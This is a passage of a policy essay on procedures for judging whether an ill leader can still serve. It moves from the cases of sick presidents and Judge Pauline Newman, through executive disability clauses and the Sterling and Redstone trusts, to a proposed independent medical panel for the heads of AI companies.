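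Mitterrand had little to fear from the Constitutional Council in 1981, since his own ministers would have had to call on it. He evidently had enough political reasons to hide his cancer anyway, which suggests that the added incentive to hide illness that Kalt describes might make only a modest difference. The doctor who wrote his health bulletins worked for him, which also shows the risk of relying on a president's promise of openness.

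By November 1994 Mitterrand's opponents controlled the government, but it still did not ask the Council to judge his capacity. Prime Minister Édouard Balladur was planning to run in the presidential election due the following spring and may have seen no advantage in an earlier one. So officials may fail to act even when they are independent of the leader.

In California, the people who can start the process depend less on the leader. Only the state supreme court can decide whether a governor is disabled, and only the Commission on the Governorship can ask it to. Five officials belong to the commission because of the jobs they hold: the leaders of the two houses of the legislature, the heads of the state's two public university systems, and the state finance director. Of these, the governor can dismiss only the finance director. The lieutenant governor, who would take over, is not a member.

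The commission went to court in 1979 over a governor's absence. Lieutenant Governor Mike Curb, a Republican, had appointed a judge while Governor Jerry Brown, a Democrat, was out of the state. The court held that Curb could make the appointment, but that Brown could withdraw it when he returned. The case is evidence that such a commission can put a question to a court, but it reveals little about cases of illness, because everyone knew that Brown had been away and no one needed to examine him.

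### Nigeria, Algeria and Venezuela

Three countries had a procedure for judging a sick president's capacity and did not use it.

| Case | Who had to act first | Who had chosen them | What would have come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2009–2010 | Two-thirds of the ministers | President Umaru Yar'Adua, with the Senate's approval | An examination by five doctors, including the president's own |
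| Algeria, 2013–2019 | The Constitutional Council, unanimously | The president chose a third, including the head; parliament and the senior courts chose the rest | A two-thirds vote of parliament |
| Venezuela, January 2013 | The Supreme Tribunal, by appointing a medical board | A National Assembly that Hugo Chávez's party controlled | The Assembly's approval of any finding of permanent incapacity |

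Yar'Adua flew to a Saudi hospital on 23 November 2009 with an inflammation around the heart. He did not send the letter that would have handed power to Vice President Goodluck Jonathan. In January a federal court gave the ministers 14 days to decide whether he was able to serve. They announced on 27 January that he was, though few if any of them had seen him for two months. The Senate president could appoint the medical panel only after the ministers had voted that Yar'Adua was unable to serve, so the panel, which might have informed their vote, never met.

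Nigeria's legislators eventually bypassed the ministers. On 9 February 2010 both houses made Jonathan acting president. In place of the missing letter, they accepted a BBC radio interview in which Yar'Adua said he was recovering. This was a strained reading of the constitution, and a healthy president could have challenged it. Yar'Adua died on 5 May. The legislators later amended the constitution so that if a president is away or unable to serve and sends no letter within 21 days, a simple majority of each house can put the vice president in charge.

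Algeria's constitution required the Constitutional Council to meet of its own accord if a serious and lasting illness made it impossible for the president to do his job. Abdelaziz Bouteflika had a stroke in April 2013, spent nearly three months in French hospitals and seldom spoke in public again. He still won a fourth term in 2014, and the Council never proposed declaring him incapacitated. Such a proposal had to be unanimous, so one loyal member could have blocked it. On 26 March 2019, after a month of mass protests against Bouteflika's plan to run for a fifth term, the army chief of staff publicly called for the use of the procedure. Bouteflika resigned a week later.

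Chávez won re-election in October 2012 and left for cancer surgery in Cuba that December. He was still there on 10 January 2013, the day his new term was to begin. The opposition wanted a medical board to establish his condition. On 9 January the Supreme Tribunal ruled that he could take the oath later and that his government would continue, and the tribunal's president said there was no reason to convene a board. Chávez died on 5 March without having taken the oath. The judges might have had a defensible legal argument about the oath, but they ruled without independent medical evidence on whether he could ever return.

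A procedure that is easy to start can also be dangerous. In November 1987 Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had seven doctors certify overnight that the 84-year-old president, Habib Bourguiba, could no longer govern. Ben Ali replaced him the next morning and ruled for 23 years. Bourguiba may really have been failing, but Ben Ali, who summoned the doctors, gained from their opinion.

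### Judge Newman's refusal

The best-documented refusal of an examination is that of Pauline Newman, who has served since 1984 on the Federal Circuit, a US court that hears patent appeals from across the country. Now 99, she is the oldest sitting federal judge. She holds her post for life, and only Congress can remove her. But a 1980 law lets an appeals court's judicial council investigate a judge's disability or misconduct, and the Federal Circuit's council consists of its active judges.

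According to CBS News' *Supreme Court declines to take up suspended 98-year-old judge's bid to hear*, Chief Judge Kimberly Moore first suggested that Judge Newman retire or take senior status, a form of semi-retirement. Newman refused, and a complaint followed in March 2023. According to Reuters' *US Supreme Court won’t hear bid by suspended judge, 98, to keep* (2026), court staff had reported "memory loss, confusion, paranoia and angry rants". That May, a committee of judges ordered her to take tests with a neuropsychologist of its choice, and she declined.

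The council found that Newman's refusal was misconduct, and in September 2023 it voted unanimously to suspend her for a year. It renewed the suspension in September 2024 and again in August 2025, but never found that she was disabled.

Newman answered with experts of her own. One, a neurosurgeon, interviewed her, scanned the blood flow in her brain and found her able to do her job. The committee then hired three experts, who disagreed with him. Her colleagues on the Judicial Council of the Federal Circuit pointed out in *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2025) that the neurosurgeon himself accepted that his scan could not rule out every form of dementia. Another of her experts had testified that he had advised her to take the neuropsychological tests. Her medical records also contained several references to forgetfulness or impaired memory.

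The council has the better argument on the medical question. The tests would have taken one day, and if Newman's own expert thought they would be useful, it was reasonable to ask for them. Newman attributed some of the staff's reports to a more complicated computer login that the court had introduced, but one member of the computer staff had noticed the decline over the previous year, before the change.

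The council's position on who should conduct the inquiry is much weaker. The judges who investigated Newman worked with her every day. She asked them to transfer the inquiry to another court, but they declined because they were judging only her refusal to take the tests and she could ask again after taking them. Yet they had to weigh their own staff's complaints about a colleague to decide whether the tests were justified. Fix the Court's *The 28 Times (And Counting) a Judicial Misconduct Complaint Has Been Transferred* (2024) quotes a filing in which Newman stated that every earlier complaint against an appeals judge that had reached this stage had gone to another circuit.

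Newman also argued that the council should stop asking for tests and decide on the evidence it had. Newman (2025) noted that none of the council's own experts had called her disabled. The council replied that it could not certify a disability to the president of the United States without the tests. If the president agreed with such a certificate, he could appoint an additional judge.

Newman's lawyer told the council that a certificate would only turn her from the court's most senior judge into its most junior, Law & Crime reported. She refused the tests, although if he was right, refusing them did her far more harm than failing them would have. He said she would not retire voluntarily either, because she had "absolutely no trust in this committee".

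The courts have largely declined to intervene in Judge Newman's dispute over her suspension. In August 2025 the appeals court in Washington, DC, held that a 2001 precedent barred it from reviewing most of her claims, according to the ABA Journal's *DC Circuit cites 'constitutional concerns' even as it rejects challenge to suspension*. The judges acknowledged that she had raised "important and serious questions", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Kills Judge Newman’s Appeal While Hinting at Constitutional Problems with* (2025). On 15 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

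The Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability, a national panel of judges, upheld Newman's latest suspension in March 2026 without taking a view on her fitness. The law allows only "temporary" suspensions, and the committee reasoned in *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2026) that this one still qualified because the council had considered new evidence and a resolution remained possible. It indicated that it might have viewed the suspension differently if it had already upheld an earlier renewal, so a council probably can't keep suspending a judge indefinitely for the same refusal.

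In August 2026 Chief Justice John Roberts moved Judge Newman's case to the Eleventh Circuit, in Atlanta, and the public found out on 6 October. Law360's *Uncertainty Surrounds Judge Newman's 11th Circ. Transfer* describes this as the neutral evaluation she had long wanted, though lawyers worry about how open it will be. An earlier transfer might have settled the matter in months. More than three years after the complaint, no official body has decided whether Newman can do her job.

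### Who should be able to start a case

These cases are few, and well known because courts, reporters or a doctor who spoke about them left a record. When colleagues quietly persuade an ailing leader to step aside, they leave much less of a record, so the known cases probably make such procedures look worse than they are. Algeria and Venezuela also had weaker checks on their presidents than the United States has. The cases show some ways a procedure can fail, but not how often it would.

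Such a body may never act if the people who must start a case owe their jobs to the leader, which is a common arrangement. Nigeria's ministers are the clearest example, and their position was much like that of a US cabinet. Moore did not owe her job to Newman, and she had no prospect of taking Newman's seat, unlike Ben Ali, who wanted Bourguiba's. Ideally, the person who starts a case should also be independent of the leader and unable to take the leader's place. Moore also helped judge the case she started, and that should be left to others.

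Neither the vice president nor the department heads fit this description. Congress, which would order the examination under Raskin's proposal, comes closer, but legislators could order one to hurt a political opponent. California's mix of legislative leaders and university heads is a more promising model for the group that orders the examination, because some of its members have careers outside politics.

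Nigeria's 21-day rule reduces the need for anyone to accuse the president of being ill. A law creating a commission in the United States could include a similar rule, making an examination automatic after a president had spent a week in hospital or three weeks out of public view. A fixed rule would be hard to use for harassment, and aides could not treat it as disloyalty. It would cover long absences like those of Yar'Adua and Chávez but miss a president with early dementia who still appeared in public every day. Yearly examinations would work better for such a case.

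### What examiners can learn without the leader

Newman's colleagues had unusually good information for people who could not examine her. They had more than a dozen statements from employees, her own emails, some of her medical records and the testimony of six experts. They considered this evidence enough to justify testing her but not enough to certify a disability.

A commission examining an unwilling president would probably reach the same result. White House aides would be less forthcoming than court staff, and Raskin's bill gives the commission no power to subpoena medical records. Its members might conclude that there was good reason to examine the president but no sound basis for declaring him unable to serve. That finding would still help a vice president, but it would not be the clear answer the commission's supporters hope for.

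Access to a leader and his medical information can also depend on other people. A Venezuelan medical board would have needed Cuba's cooperation to see Chávez, and Mitterrand's doctor kept the president's illness secret for more than a decade. Any law that lets a panel examine a president should therefore also let it see his medical records and question his physicians. Some physicians would probably resist even then, as suggested by the refusal of Biden's physician, Kevin O'Connor, to answer Congress's questions in 2025.

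### The price of refusal

Raskin's commission would have to take into account a president's refusal to be examined, which treats the refusal as evidence about his condition. The Federal Circuit's council instead treated Newman's refusal as misconduct. That was fairer in one respect, because the council could penalise her without guessing why she refused. People refuse examinations because they are ill and afraid of the result, but also because they value their privacy or distrust the examiners.

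Congress cannot copy this penalty for presidents. Section 4 applies only to a president who is unable to serve, and a healthy president who refuses to be examined is still able to serve. The only formal punishment for misconduct is impeachment, and legislators would probably hesitate to remove a president for declining a memory test. The national panel noted that no judicial council had ever referred a judge for possible impeachment for refusing to cooperate with a disability investigation.

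Delay also affects a judge and a president differently. While Newman fought the order, her colleagues heard the cases she would have heard, so waiting hurt her more than it hurt the court. A president who refuses an examination keeps all his powers in the meantime, so he benefits from delay.

The remaining penalty for refusing an examination is political. A commission could announce that the president had refused its request to examine him. Most of his supporters would probably forgive him, especially if they believed his opponents had picked the doctors. He would find a refusal harder to defend if he had agreed to the examination before taking office and had helped to choose one of the examiners, as a Kenyan president can. Newman gave up her cases for three years rather than take tests ordered by a committee she distrusted, so a neutral panel at the start might well have achieved more than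 a heavier penalty.

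## How companies and family trusts judge the capacity of those who control them

Many executives sign employment contracts that set out how a doctor will examine them and decide whether illness has left them unable to work. Some wealthy families put similar rules in the trusts that hold their businesses. Courts can enforce the rules in both.

### Disability clauses in executive contracts

Precision BioSciences, an American gene-editing company, has a typical clause in its executive contracts. Law Insider, a database of contracts that includes many filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reproduces the text. If the company and the executive disagree about whether the executive is disabled, the procedure is:

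1. They try to agree on an independent physician.
2. If they can't, each side appoints a physician, and those two choose a third.
3. The third physician decides in writing, and the decision is "final and conclusive for all purposes" of the contract.
4. If the finding is disability, the company gives written notice and the job ends on the date in the notice.

Law Insider lists 46 contracts with nearly identical wording on choosing the physician.

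Definitions of disability vary, but they usually combine an impairment with its effect on the job. A 2023 agreement on CapEdge, a site that collects company filings, defines disability as "a physical or mental illness or disability that prevents" the executive from working. Most contracts also have a waiting period, often of three to six months, so that a company can't use a short illness to end someone's employment. Some rely on a doctor's prognosis instead. One clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Termination Due to Disability Clause in Contracts* lets a physician make the finding if the incapacity is likely to last at least another 90 days.

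A disability clause that favours the company lets it pick the physician. The executive consents in advance to examinations, agrees to provide medical information and waives doctor-patient privilege. Because of that waiver, a doctor who examined the executive could not cite privilege, as Biden's physician could when Congress questioned him. After a finding of disability, pay and benefits stop immediately, except for a few items such as part of the base salary.

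The three-physician method is fairer because neither side controls the final choice. It still lets one doctor decide whether someone can do a particular job, a question on which the Swiss psychiatrists often disagreed. Companies can accept that risk because the clause mainly determines what they owe the executive. A board can usually dismiss a chief executive without any medical finding. These contracts are therefore a good model for choosing an examiner, but weak evidence that a powerful person would give up control after a bad result. They are also of little use against an owner who has enough votes to replace the board.

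### When a listed company must disclose an illness

No US securities rule specifically requires a listed company to disclose its chief executive's illness. However, the company must file a report within four business days of a decision that the chief executive will resign, retire or lose the job. *When the Private Becomes Public* (Handy and Landefeld, 2016) explains that this requirement also covers a temporary handover of duties, based on SEC staff guidance that a company must report both a finance chief's temporary replacement and the finance chief's return. None of these reports has to include a diagnosis.

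If an ill chief executive keeps working, disclosure depends largely on whether the illness is "material", meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important when voting or trading. Lawyers weigh how likely the illness is to affect the company and how serious the effect would be. A famous founder's cancer is more likely to be material than the same illness in a recently hired manager. Stock exchanges require companies to disclose material facts promptly, with some exceptions. A company that knows of a material illness can't trade its own shares while keeping the illness secret.

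A company that does discuss an illness must not mislead investors. In June 2008 an Apple spokesperson attributed Steve Jobs's appearance to a "common bug", but about six months later he took extended medical leave. The SEC reportedly investigated, apparently without taking action. The airline United Continental was much more open when its chief executive, Oscar Munoz, had a heart attack on 15 October 2015. It announced the next day that he was in hospital, and the following Monday it named an acting chief executive.

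These rules work best when someone obviously has to take over. A chief executive with early dementia who insists on working may never trigger a report, and the law leaves the board "substantial discretion", according to Fenwick's *A Senior Executive Is Seriously Ill*. Whoever is doing the chief executive's job must sign the company's annual and quarterly reports, which makes a long absence harder to hide. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. Most other disclosure rules would stay the same, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026), but companies that switched would file fewer signed reports that could reveal an absence.

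### Donald Sterling and the Los Angeles Clippers

Donald Sterling lost control of the Los Angeles Clippers, a professional basketball team, because of a clause in his family trust. He and his wife, Rochelle, set up the trust in 1998 and were both trustees. It owned the team and real estate worth about $2.5 billion. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Sterling v. Sterling* (2015), a trustee had to give up the role if two licensed physicians examined him and certified in writing that he was incapacitated. Both physicians had to assess capacity as a regular part of their practice, and neither could be related to a trustee or beneficiary. GeriPal's *Financial Capacity, Alzheimer's, and Donald Sterling* adds that his regular doctor could have certified his incapacity alone.

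On 26 April 2014 a recording of Sterling making racist remarks became public. The National Basketball Association (NBA) banned him for life and moved to end the family's ownership of the team. Sterling at first wanted to sell. On 22 May he authorised Shelly in writing to negotiate, and on 28 May he accepted the $2 billion offer she had negotiated with Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft. But he then refused to sign the sale agreement and said he would sue. Shelly used two doctors' findings to remove him as trustee.

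Meril Platzer, a neurologist, had examined Sterling on 19 May. He could not spell "world" backwards, and when she asked him to count down from 100 in sevens, he got no further than 93. After also reviewing a brain scan, she diagnosed Alzheimer's disease, which she thought he had probably had for five years. James Spar, a geriatric psychiatrist, found that Sterling's test results fitted early Alzheimer's or another brain disease, and concluded that he was "substantially unable to manage his finances and resist fraud and undue influence".

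Platzer examined Sterling three days before he authorised the negotiations. If she was right, he was already unfit to be a trustee when he approved the sale. Shelly relied on his approval until he changed his mind, and then on the doctors. The doctors may have been right, but a relative with a stake in the outcome could choose when to use their findings.

Sterling's lawyers did not plan to call anyone to rebut the medical findings, according to Westside Today (2014). They argued instead that the doctors had examined him without telling him why. The probate judge found that Sterling had taken part willingly. The judge also accepted evidence that doctors need not warn patients of an examination's possible legal consequences, and that a warning could make a patient tense and affect the results. Giving no warning may be good medical practice, but someone who could lose control of a $2 billion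 team has good reason to want a lawyer's advice or a second opinion first. Sterling's objections under medical privacy law also failed, Foster Garvey reported.

On 9 June Sterling tried to escape the clause by revoking the trust. The judge held that Shelly could still sell the team while winding up the trust's affairs. On 28 July, less than seven weeks after Shelly went to court, the judge confirmed Sterling's removal and told her to complete the sale. He used a California law that lets such an order take effect despite an appeal if there is a risk of imminent loss. Sponsors, players and the coach were threatening to leave, and Ballmer had offered $400 million more than the next bidder. The sale closed on 12 August. Sterling's appeal failed fifteen months later, and by then the court could not have undone the sale.

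California's legal test also helped the decision survive appeal. Under it, a diagnosis alone does not prove incapacity. There must be a deficit in a mental function, such as memory or reasoning, and evidence that it affects the kind of decision in question. The appeal judges linked Sterling's deficits to the trustee's duties, which included managing about 150 apartment buildings and $480 million of debt. Their comparison of what he could no longer do with what the role required is much more useful than a general impairment rating.

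### Sumner Redstone and the control of Viacom and CBS

Sumner Redstone's trust set out how he could be found incapacitated, but the dispute over him ended without any official finding on his capacity. Through his family company, National Amusements, Redstone held 80% of the voting shares in the media companies Viacom and CBS. If he died or became incapacitated, seven trustees would control those shares by majority vote. They were to include his daughter, Shari, and Viacom's chief executive, Philippe Dauman, who described the arrangement to investors, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Viacom CEO Philippe Dauman explains Sumner Redstone succession planning* (2015). A finding of incapacity required either a court ruling or a document signed by three doctors, according to a petition from Redstone's lawyers summarised in The New York Times' *Redstone and Viacom Executives Go to Court Against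 Each Other* (2016).

Redstone's former companion, Manuela Herzer, brought the first challenge. She sued in November 2015 after he removed her as the person who would oversee his health care if he became incapacitated. Next TV's *Redstone Lawyers Fight Incompetency Claims* reported that he had chosen Dauman to replace her. In court papers, Dauman described Redstone as "engaged, attentive, and as opinionated as ever". A judge dismissed the case in May 2016 without deciding whether Redstone was competent.

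On 20 May 2016 Redstone removed Dauman and another Viacom director, George Abrams, from the trust and from the National Amusements board. Three days later they sued in Massachusetts. They now said Redstone could not stand, walk, read, write or speak coherently, and accused Shari of manipulating him, which she denied. Redstone, who was about to turn 93, might have declined sharply in six months. But Dauman raised the question only after losing his position, and Shari stood to gain from his removal, so neither was a neutral witness.

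The medical evidence also came from people close to the dispute. Spar, the psychiatrist who had found Sterling incapable, examined Redstone twice in May. He found only a "mild degree" of age-related cognitive impairment and concluded that Redstone had the capacity to remove the two trustees, according to a statement from Redstone's spokesman in Fortune (2016). Fortune also reported that Redstone's own physician, who saw him at least twice a week, had noticed no recent decline. Dauman's lawyers wanted an "immediate medical evaluation" by a neutral doctor (Los Angeles Times, *Sumner Redstone should undergo an 'immediate medical evaluation,' Viacom CEO says*, 2016) and later asked the court to order an examination and the release of six years of medical records (Fortune, *Viacom CEO Asks Court to Order Medical Exam of Sumner Redstone*, 2016).

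Spar's two opinions are compatible because he was answering different questions. He judged whether Sterling could manage a large and complicated trust, but only whether Redstone could decide to remove two people from a trust. Someone who can no longer run a company may still know whom he trusts. Redstone's decision was simpler, but it affected who would control Viacom, and Spar's opinion did not establish that Redstone could run the company.

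On 16 June National Amusements moved to replace five Viacom directors, including Dauman, although Redstone was "barely able to utter a sentence", according to Elkind (2016) in *Sumner Redstone Acts to Replace 5 Board Members, Including Viacom CEO*. Viacom's lead independent director, Frederick Salerno, challenged the move in a Delaware court, which ordered the parties to preserve the status quo while it considered the case. For two months, investors and employees did not know who would run the company.

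Redstone's lawyers prepared for a finding that he was incapacitated. They had the people who would then take over approve his decisions at the same time he did, so that the decisions would stand whether or not he was competent. His law firm, Hueston Hennigan, writes in *Securing Control of a Media Empire* that this made his mental capacity "practically, if not legally, immaterial". Redstone also claimed the support of four of the seven trustees, enough to remove Dauman and Abrams even if they won their case, according to Financial Advisor's *Redstone's Lawyer Says Media Mogul Is Old, Not Impaired*.

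The parties settled on 18 August, and the five new directors joined the board. Dauman resigned as chief executive and received about $72 million, according to Fortune's *Viacom CEO to Resign Immediately* (2016). In Viacom's *Confidential Settlement and Release Agreement* (2016), nobody admitted that Redstone was incapacitated, and the parties promised not to challenge his capacity to sign it. In 2018 one of Redstone's grandsons asked a court to appoint a guardian to act for Redstone in his remaining lawsuits, according to *It Is Not a Coincidence* (2018). That request is weak evidence about Redstone's condition more than two years earlier, but it explains why people continued to doubt the outcome.

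### Consent, successors and courts

Sterling's clause worked partly because he had agreed to it long before anyone had a reason to use it, so he could hardly complain that his opponents had invented the rule. But the Journal of Accountancy's *Boilerplate Trust Clauses* points out that few people pay attention to such clauses when they sign. Their consent may therefore not be well informed. A trustee or executive should discuss the clause with a lawyer and choose the examiners, or at least the method of choosing them, while healthy.

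Prior consent also offers little protection if the person can withdraw it. Sterling tried to do so by revoking the trust, and Redstone could change who would succeed him while others were questioning his capacity. A trust could suspend the powers to revoke it and to change successors once someone requests an examination. The suspension should end after perhaps 30 days unless the examiners find a serious impairment, so that an accuser can't disrupt a healthy owner's affairs for months.

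Shelly was already a trustee when the doctors made their findings, so she could take over immediately. Redstone's successors were also named in advance, but the two sides were fighting over who they should be. In Sterling's case, a court could quickly confirm the transfer and let it take effect despite an appeal. Under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, courts might refuse to settle a similar dispute over a president.

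Neither family had a good way to keep interested people out of the process. Sterling's trust barred doctors related to the family but did not stop his wife, Shelly, from using doctors she had found. The three-physician method in executive contracts would have been fairer, because each side would have helped choose the examiner. Executive contracts can also make an examination compulsory. Law Insider reproduces one that requires the executive to submit to a reasonable number of examinations and lets a legal guardian arrange them if the executive is not competent. If Sterling had refused to see the doctors, Shelly could not have used the two-physician route.

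Both men lost much of their privacy by going to court. The published opinion in Sterling's case includes his mistakes on the spelling and arithmetic tests, and newspapers reported that Redstone needed a feeding tube. Making an independent doctor's finding final keeps more of these details out of court, but leaves an executive with little recourse if the doctor is wrong.

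## What an independent panel for the heads of AI companies would need

A disability clause in an executive's contract works because somebody other than the executive can enforce it. At some of the companies that develop the most capable AI models, the board could replace an ailing chief executive immediately, but at others the chief executive controls the votes that elect the board.

### Who can remove the head of an AI company

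| Company | Who could replace the head | Could the head block it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board, whose members a nonprofit foundation appoints | Not by voting |
| Anthropic | The board, most of whose members an independent trust elects | Not alone |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Alphabet | No |
| Meta | The board | Yes, because Mark Zuckerberg has most of the shareholder votes |
| xAI | Holders of a special class of shares in its parent, SpaceX | Yes, because Elon Musk controls that class |

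OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' profits. Only the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. Delaware News (2025) lists this among the commitments that the state's attorney general obtained before letting OpenAI restructure. Under a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the arrangement lasts as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares.

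OpenAI's directors can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the foundation can replace directors who refuse to act. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, according to Fortune (2026), so if the board were slow to respond to an illness, the foundation probably would be too. Fortune also reports that Altman selected the current board. A critic it interviewed argued that OpenAI's rules must work for decades, under successors who may be less congenial than today's directors. An incapacity rule should meet the same standard, and it would be easier to write before anyone knows which leader's illness it will first apply to.

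A legal power to dismiss a leader may not be enough, as OpenAI's case shows. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He was back four days later. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that employees had revolted and investors had pressed for his return, and that most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

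Anthropic's arrangements are more elaborate. In November it priced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), but the buyers got almost no say in who runs the company. Its October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes how two bodies divide control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. A separate company owned by seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) puts the trust's share of the board at four of seven seats.

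If the chief executive, Dario Amodei, fell ill and refused to step aside, the trustees could not suspend him themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them authority over day-to-day management. The trustees would have to rely on the directors they had elected, and replace any who would not act.

This is a better safeguard than most companies have, but it has weak points. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, and a vote on his own capacity would surely be one. Amodei's sister Daniela is the company's president and chairs the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that she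 would also join the committee that nominates directors. She might well be the first to notice a decline in her brother, but the Sterling and Redstone disputes show the risk of leaving relatives to decide what happens next.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

However, no single founder controls the 50.1%. This is a real protection, because an impaired founder would have only one voice among seven. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days.

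Alphabet can replace the head of Google DeepMind, which is one of its divisions. Alphabet's chief executive has final authority over DeepMind's models, so a panel would have to cover that job too. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive posts in 2019 but together kept a majority of the votes, so an ailing chief executive could not stay without their support.

Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, has about 61% of the votes but owns roughly 13% of the shares, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Holders of just over 92% of the votes took part in Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, Barchart reported, and the outside investors' proposals all failed. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares, he cast roughly two-thirds of the votes at the meeting, enough to outvote all the other shareholders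 combined.

Musk's position is stronger still. SpaceX absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*, and Musk is the combined company's chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. He held 85.1% of the votes in May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* (2026), which relies on Reuters, reports that the company told investors that only the owners of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, could remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. Musk controls those shares, and the clause, as reported, makes no exception for illness.

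Public information about these companies mostly concerns votes and appointments. Anthropic comes closest to planning for a founder's absence, because each of its seven founders can confidentially name ranked successors, according to Dina (2026) in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. But the list is useful only after someone has decided that a founder can no longer serve. The trust agreement might cover that decision, but loops noted in October that Anthropic had not published it.

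If Zuckerberg or Musk could no longer manage his affairs, whoever had legal authority over his shares in Meta or SpaceX would vote them. That might be a trustee or a relative with a power of attorney. Control of a leading AI developer could then depend on a family's estate plan, as control of Viacom and CBS depended on Redstone's.

### Why a board might still want a panel

A board can dismiss a chief executive without proving illness, as OpenAI's directors did with Altman, so a panel would usually be legally redundant at OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet. Its value there would lie more in making it easier for hesitant directors to act, which is what Abrams wanted his six doctors to do for hesitant officials.

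Directors may put off a painful decision about a leader they admire, and employees may not accept their reasons when they finally make it. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, it told staff little more than that he had not been candid. That complaint was about his honesty, not his health, so a medical finding would have been irrelevant. If a leader's health were in question, though, employees would find it much harder to dismiss a finding of serious impairment by doctors with no stake in the company than a brief explanation from the board.

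A panel could also weaken a board. A chief executive who had just passed an examination might argue that the directors no longer had grounds to remove him. The company's charter should therefore state that a favourable report does not limit the board's ordinary power to dismiss him.

The panel would make the most difference at Meta and SpaceX, where nobody can outvote the founder. It would also be hardest to create there, since the founder would have to agree to it, much as a president would have to sign a law creating a commission. But a founder has better reasons to agree than a president. Much of his wealth is in the company, and he may want to spare his family a public fight over his mental capacity. He may also need to raise money for the company. In October KSL carried a report that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for its AI expansion. Investors are in the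 best position to ask for a panel just before they invest.

The problem extends beyond two men. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, which is how founders usually keep control.

### Authority that the head cannot revoke

Sterling tried to escape his incapacity clause by revoking the trust that contained it. A panel for the head of an AI company would need a firmer legal basis, and there are several options.

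| Legal basis | What it could do | How the head might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Employment contract | Require examinations and waive doctor-patient privilege | A friendly board could waive the clause |
| Company charter | Apply to every future head | A head with most of the votes could amend it with the board's help |
| Special share | Put the panel's powers in outside hands | Only with the outside holder's consent |
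| Licence or agreement with a regulator | Make the panel a condition of doing business | A later government could drop the condition |
| Statute | Cover every company above a certain size | Lobbying could get it repealed |

A special share looks the most promising, because Anthropic already has one that works in a similar way. The trust's Class T share has no economic value but carries the right to elect most of the board. Under the charter that loops examined, nobody could convert it into an ordinary share without the trust's consent. A company could issue a similar share that gives a small trust the power to appoint the panel, enforce its findings and veto any change to its rules.

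OpenAI's restructuring is a precedent for conditions imposed from outside. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured from the company. A promise to maintain an independent medical panel could easily have been another. Such bargains are possible only when a company needs something from the state, and they achieve little unless officials enforce them.

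A statute would cover Meta and SpaceX without their founders' consent. It would also bring politicians closer to choosing who runs AI companies. The safest version would require each company to have a panel that meets a set standard, but give officials no power to appoint its members or open a case.

Whatever its basis, the panel's finding must also apply to the founder's votes. If Meta's charter let a panel suspend Zuckerberg as chief executive but left him with 61% of the votes, he could elect directors who would reinstate him. During a suspension, someone the founder named while healthy should vote his shares. This person should not work for the company or a large investor. They could fill an empty board seat but should not be able to approve a sale or merger, because a founder who recovers ought to get back roughly the company he left.

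### Who chooses the examiners and who can call them

Directors chosen by a chief executive may be as reluctant to question that person's capacity as Nigeria's ministers were to question President Yar'Adua's, so these directors should not choose the examiners on their own.

A panel of five would be large enough. A national academy of medicine could name three physicians, including a neurologist and a psychiatrist. The independent directors, or a body like Anthropic's trust, could name someone who has run a large technology company and understands what the job demands. The head would choose the fifth member while still healthy, as a Kenyan president can choose one member of a tribunal. No member should own shares in the company or a competitor, and the company should pay members the same fee whatever they find.

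Section 4's majority requirement does not apply to companies, so a charter could require four votes out of five. The three doctors would then need the vote of at least one member who was not chosen for medical knowledge, and the head's own nominee could not block a finding alone. The drawback is that any two members could block a finding against an impaired head.

The power to open a case should belong to people who neither owe their jobs to the head nor hope to succeed him. A lead independent director qualifies at Anthropic, where the trust can protect a director from the founders. At a company like Meta, even an independent director needs the founder's votes to stay on the board. Senior employees and the head's own doctor should therefore be able to write directly to the panel's chair, and the panel should decide whether to open a case. The panel could also examine the head once a year,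 as Abrams proposed for presidents, which would catch some slow illnesses that nobody wanted to report.

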